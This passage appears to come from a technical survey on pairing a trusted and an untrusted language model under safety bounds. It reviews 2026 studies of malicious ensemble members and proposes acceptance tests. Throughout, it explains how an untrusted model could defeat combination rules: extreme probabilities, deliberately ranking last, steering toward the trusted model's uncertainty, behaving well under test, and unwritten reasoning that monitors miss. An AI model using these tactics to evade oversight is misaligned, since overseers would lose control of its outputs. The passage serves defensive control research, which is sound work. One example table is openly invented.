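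They prove a limit on unnecessary interference. If the model answers safely with probability s on every prompt, the filter disrupts at most this share of the responses that would have been safe anyway:

c/(1 − c) × (1 − s)/s.

For a model that is safe 95 percent of the time, a threshold of 0.5 gives at most 5.3 percent, and a threshold of 0.8 gives at most 21 percent. The proof assumes exact values, so an operator with estimated values has to set the threshold using a separate sample of safe responses.

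The value is the nearest thing in text to the Simplex boundary, but it estimates whether the response will end safely if the same model keeps writing. With an untrusted model, that estimate rests on how the model behaved when the researchers collected the training data, and the model may behave differently later. To decide when to hand over, the operator needs the probability that the response will end safely if the trusted model writes the rest. A classifier trained on the trusted model's continuations would estimate this, and the software could switch when the estimate fell too low. This would still be an estimate, whereas the Simplex boundary is calculated.

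### Signals an untrusted model can influence

The untrusted model has very different degrees of influence over the signals that these systems use.

| Signal | What the untrusted model can change |
|---|---|
| Its own confidence, spread of probabilities or request for help | The signal itself |
| Similarity between the two models, or their match rate | Its half of the comparison |
| The trusted model's confidence | Only the earlier text that the trusted model reads |
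| A classifier's score | Only the text that the classifier reads |
| The trusted model's probability for a proposed token | Only the choice of token and the earlier text |

The signals in the first two rows help decide when the stronger model's help is worth having, but they can't establish that accepting it is safe. The other signals are harder for the untrusted model to influence, but it can still do so. For example, if the trusted model hands over whenever it is unsure, the untrusted model can steer the text towards subjects on which the trusted model is often unsure.

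An operator can let a router use any signal to request the untrusted model, and use the influence budget to decide separately whether that model may write. Before drawing a token, the software checks whether any token's probability is higher under the untrusted model than under the trusted model by more bits than remain in the budget. If so, the trusted model writes that step. Otherwise, the untrusted model writes it, and the software deducts the chosen token's increase in probability, measured in bits, from the budget.

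The whole response then stays within the budget even if the untrusted model fully controls the router. The check is strict, because one very unlikely token in a vocabulary of 100,000 can cause it to fail. The software can remove such tokens from the untrusted model's distribution, rescale the rest and check again. Unlike most routers, this system has to run the trusted model at every position, so it loses much of the computational saving that arbitration was meant to provide.

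## Testing the system with a member that misbehaves

Most of the ensembles described so far contained only ordinary models, and the safety tests mainly used misleading prompts. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead added a deliberately bad model to a functioning group of models and measured how much worse the group's answers became.

### One bad model among six

The group began as five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on different material such as mathematics, Python or instruction following. They then added a sixth copy and made it malicious in one of four ways:

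- They gave it a prompt that described a deceitful character and told it to answer wrongly from time to time.
- They steered it by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it ran.
- They fine-tuned it on wrong or unsafe answers.
- They trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward reversed, so that bad answers scored well.

Yang and colleagues combined the models in eight ways. Two were routers, which sent each question to a single model. Two text methods had the models debate or comment on each other's answers, and two logit methods combined the models' raw scores at every token. The remaining two merged the models' parameters into one model before generating any text. They tested these methods on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions.

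The table shows scores out of 100 on three of the datasets, before and after the researchers added the model trained on reversed rewards. CocoNot tests whether a model refuses requests it should refuse, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Method | CocoNot | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model router | 56.8 → 36.8 | 57.6 → 45.9 | 89.3 → 83.6 |
| Graph router | 61.3 → 18.4 | 73.8 → 72.8 | 64.3 → 36.4 |
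| Debate | 29.8 → 24.2 | 65.3 → 72.6 | 87.1 → 77.9 |
| Feedback | 29.6 → 25.4 | 66.7 → 66.3 | 64.3 → 66.4 |
| Logit averaging | 49.9 → 45.4 | 59.6 → 61.3 | 82.9 → 85.0 |
| Logit contrast | 51.9 → 55.6 | 56.5 → 22.0 | 85.0 → 79.3 |
| Greedy merging | 44.4 → 43.0 | 53.5 → 53.5 | 72.9 → 72.9 |
| DARE-TIES merging | 54.9 → 52.9 | 49.5 → 52.3 | 81.4 → 83.6 |

Routing lost the most performance. Averaged over the ten datasets, the graph router lost up to 35 percent and the language-model router up to 22 percent, both when the misbehaving member was the steered model. A router hands the whole answer to one model, so the other models can't offset a bad choice. The steered model solved no GSM8K problems by itself, and the graph router's score on them fell from 73.8 to 26.0, so the router evidently kept choosing it. Debate and feedback lost at most 5 and 7 percent on average, and logit averaging had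 no average loss.

Some scores rose when the ensemble included the malicious model. The test compares five models with six, so part of each change may come from adding a sixth model, malicious or not. An ensemble with an ordinary sixth model would have been a better baseline.

### What the logit result leaves open

Averaging logits is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and renormalising. Yang and colleagues attribute the robustness of this averaging to each model's small weight. On HumanEval, the malicious model solved none of the problems alone and the group still solved 85 percent, which supports their explanation.

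The GSM8K score is much less informative because the malicious model solved 34.8 percent of the problems alone, slightly more than the unmodified Qwen model's 33.1 percent, so including it could do little harm. On CocoNot, the dataset closest to oversight, logit averaging lost 4.5 points, but small gains elsewhere offset that loss in the average.

The setup was also much easier than an oversight pair. The malicious model was one of six, and it shared its base model and tokenizer with the rest, so the software had nothing to convert. The researchers also tested a group of five models from different developers, but only with the graph router and debate on GSM8K, where the malicious model lowered the score in five of eight cases. Adding more malicious models did far more damage. With five in the pool, performance in the routing and debate tests fell by 88 percent on CocoNot and 59 percent on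 GSM8K.

Above all, nobody had trained the malicious model to exploit the combination rule. One hostile model out of six can defeat a geometric mean if its probabilities are extreme enough. If the other five each give an unsafe token a probability of 0.001 and a safe one 0.999, the sixth can raise the unsafe token's combined probability to 50 percent by giving it nearly 1 and the safe token 10⁻¹⁵. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) makes the same point based on research on distributed machine learning, where simple averaging can fail even if only a small minority of participants are hostile.

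Logit contrast is more exposed. It ranks the models by performance and computes

best model's logits + 0.2 × (best model's logits − worst model's logits).

Like the anti-expert described earlier, the worst model has a negative weight, so it can raise a token's score by giving that token almost no probability. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ multiplies the score by 10,000. A hostile model could ensure that it ranks last by failing the questions used for the ranking. If it ranked first, it would mostly determine the text.

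Benchmark averages also miss rare harms. The largest test sets had 1,000 questions, so a flaw in one answer in 1,000 would typically change the score by a tenth of a point.

### Removing the bad model

Yang and colleagues also tried outside supervisors, which scored each model's initial answer and disabled the lowest-scoring models before the group started working together. One supervisor was a Qwen model used as a judge, and the other was a reward model. On average they restored about 95 to 97 percent of the original performance. Recovery was weaker on CocoNot, where it averaged 89 percent across the defences and fell to about 75 percent in the worst case.

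The researchers tested this only on the routers and the text methods, and they list logit-level defences as an open question. The malicious model was also unusually easy for the reward model to detect, because it had been trained on that reward model's reversed scores. A supervisor that judges initial answers would miss a model that behaves well until the group starts writing.

### A closer test of the veto

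In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested the renormalised minimum, a rule closer to a veto, which they applied at every token. In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of one base model to end each answer with a joke. They also trained one copy to begin each answer with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". A good rule should keep the joke, which both copies learned, and drop both prefixes.

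They report that agreement rules of this kind suppressed the unwanted behaviour and kept the shared behaviour. In a more practical test, the combination still classified users' requests correctly and gave less of the unsafe medical advice that fine-tuning had introduced. Most of their results come from a new model trained on the combined output, but that model behaved much like the combination.

Neither copy adjusted its probabilities to exploit renormalisation, which is how an untrusted model defeats the minimum rule. The samples were also too small to rule out rare harms. With 320 responses in the prefix test and 80 in the medical test, even a clean result would only rule out rates above about 0.9 and 3.7 percent, respectively. But the design is worth copying, because Narang and colleagues scored the benefit and the harm separately and included an abstaining method as a baseline.

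### An acceptance test for a pair

An operator can test a particular trusted-untrusted pair in four parts:

1. Run the trusted model alone, the untrusted model alone and the pair on the same prompts, and record risk, usefulness, abstention and delay for each.
2. Replace the untrusted model's probabilities with the worst ones possible and check whether the claimed bound holds.
3. Test the vocabulary conversion separately.
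4. Repeat the checks on long outputs and on series of requests.

The operator should set the acceptable values beforehand, and needs all three systems in the first part. Yun and colleagues note that a weak member can raise a wrong token to the top of the combined distribution, so a pair may do worse than the untrusted model for reasons unrelated to safety. The operator should also be able to recognise the harm reliably, as in the hidden-message image test, where a decoder could check every picture.

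#### Worst-case probabilities

In the second part, a small program replaces the untrusted model and supplies whatever numbers do the most damage under the rule. To promote a harmful token, it might report smaller and smaller probabilities for all the others. If the harmful token's final probability keeps rising, the rule puts no useful bound on the program's influence.

The program should also send malformed numbers, such as negative values, infinities, probabilities that do not sum to one, and NaN, the special value computers use for undefined results. Checking whether NaN is above a limit always returns false, so software that blocks a token only when this check returns true would let the token through.

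To check a whole response, the operator picks a harmful text y that the trusted model would almost never write and has the program promote each token of y in turn. The software then adds up the bits of influence along the text, as it does for an influence budget. If the budget is K bits, the total must never exceed K. Each text needs only one pass, even if the trusted model would write it once in a trillion draws, because the software calculates the text's probability instead of waiting for it to appear.

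The calculation has to follow the altered text. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why in a related setting. They split the training data into parts, train a model on each and let the models vote on every token. If the winning token leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, an attacker who corrupts k training examples can't change it, even if each corrupted example gives them full control of one model's vote. But this guarantee assumes the earlier tokens stay the same. An attacker who changes "Add" to "Pipette" at the start of a laboratory instruction also changes every later vote, including the one on the dose. A test that alters one token at a time in an otherwise honest answer would also miss these later changes.

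#### Conversion, length and repetition

Zeng and colleagues trace ensemble failures both to mismatched tokens and to inconsistencies between the models, and an overall score does not separate the two. To test the token conversion alone, the operator can set the untrusted model's permitted influence to zero. The pair should then behave exactly like the trusted model, so any change in risk or accuracy comes from the software. The operator still has to run the checks for false approvals described earlier, using names, program code and other scripts that the system will handle in use.

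Testing outputs of 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens shows whether the bound covers the whole response. If it does, the largest total stays at K bits for all three lengths. If the rule limits only individual tokens, the largest total grows with output length.

To test repeated requests, the operator can split one harm into parts, such as a flaw spread over several files, and have the worst-case program attempt them over a series of requests. It also helps to restart the software midway and open several sessions at once, because a budget that resets on restart or is separate for each session does not limit the series as a whole.

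Rare harmful answers also add up in ordinary use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful behaviour, then uses the most dangerous queries to predict how risk will grow with the number of requests. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per request, which may look small in a test, means about 1,000 harmful answers over a million requests.

### How many clean trials

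If a system's true risk is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, a system with exactly that risk must have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995.

Kaur (2026) reaches the same figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With only 520 prompts, the size of one widely used safety benchmark, a system with that risk would pass 59 percent of the time. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

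Reworded versions of one prompt provide less evidence than the same number of separate prompts. As a rough guide, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 1,580 independent trials.

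The check that recognises harm can also fail, so the operator should test it on a model known to cause the harm. If it catches 90 percent of the known cases, the required number of clean trials rises from 2,995 to about 3,330. For much rarer harms, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes steering the model and using statistical methods for rare events, which takes fewer samples than waiting for harmful outputs to occur.

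### Reading an example

Suppose an operator tests a pair that writes short programs. The budget is 2 bits per response, so no response should be more than four times as likely from the pair as from the trusted model. The harm is a particular security flaw, and the operator wants the risk to be below 1 in 1,000. **All the figures in this table are invented.** Each row covers 3,000 independent tasks.

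| System | Flawed programs | Tasks solved | Declined | Average time | Largest q(y)/p(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model alone | 0 | 41% | 6% | 2.0 s | 1 |
| Untrusted model alone | 6 | 78% | 1% | 5.0 s | no limit |
| Pair | 0 | 57% | 4% | 6.2 s | 4.0 |
| Pair, with numbers chosen to cause the flaw | 3 | 39% | 6% | 6.2 s | 4.0 |
| Pair, with numbers chosen to spoil answers | 0 | 22% | 21% | 6.2 s | 4.0 |

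The last column comes first, because a single value above 4 would prove that the software does not enforce its bound. None appears here.

The pair wrote no flawed programs in its ordinary run, which puts its risk below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. It also looks safer than the untrusted model alone. If the two had the same risk, all six flaws would come from the untrusted model working alone in only about one in 64 tests. But both results depend on how the untrusted model behaved during the test, and a model that recognised the test could have behaved well on purpose.

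With numbers chosen to cause the flaw, the pair wrote three flawed programs in 3,000 tasks, a rate of 1 in 1,000. The 95 percent upper limit is about 2.6 in 1,000, so the pair misses its target. This is consistent with the trusted model's record of zero flaws in 3,000 tasks, because its true risk could still be just under 1 in 1,000, and the bound allows the pair's risk to be up to four times that.

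To meet the target through the bound, the operator has to show that the trusted model's risk is below 1 in 4,000, which takes about 12,000 clean trials of that model alone. If the operator halves the permitted factor to 2, about 6,000 are enough. These trials are better evidence than more runs of the pair because the untrusted model takes no part in them and cannot influence the result. But if the three flaws reflect the pair's true rate, the trusted model's risk is at least 1 in 4,000, and the operator would expect about three flaws in 12,000 trials. The operator would then need a smaller factor or a better trusted model.

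The pair's solve rate was 16 points higher than the trusted model's and 21 points lower than the untrusted model's. The last row shows that the gain over the trusted model depends on the untrusted model's cooperation. When the numbers were chosen to spoil answers, the pair solved barely half as many tasks as the trusted model and declined more than three times as often. The risk bound permits this, but an operator can watch for it in use by sending some tasks to the trusted model alone, and can switch the untrusted model off if the pair falls behind. The pair also took 24 percent longer than the untrusted model, which may be acceptable for programs but not for live conversation.

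### Reasoning that is never written down

All of these tests examine text and the probabilities assigned to it. But a model can also work through part of a problem without writing any steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

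A bound on the output holds whatever the untrusted model computes internally, because it restricts the text itself. But no test of the visible text can show whether a series of small, permitted word choices is accidental or planned. The model doesn't have to write the plan down, because it rereads the whole text at each step and can work out the same plan again.

Unwritten reasoning matters more in the trusted model, because the bound is a multiple of that model's risk in actual use. If the trusted model could recognise a test and behave better during it, 12,000 clean trials would be weak evidence of its risk afterwards, and the pair's risk could exceed its target even though the bound still held.
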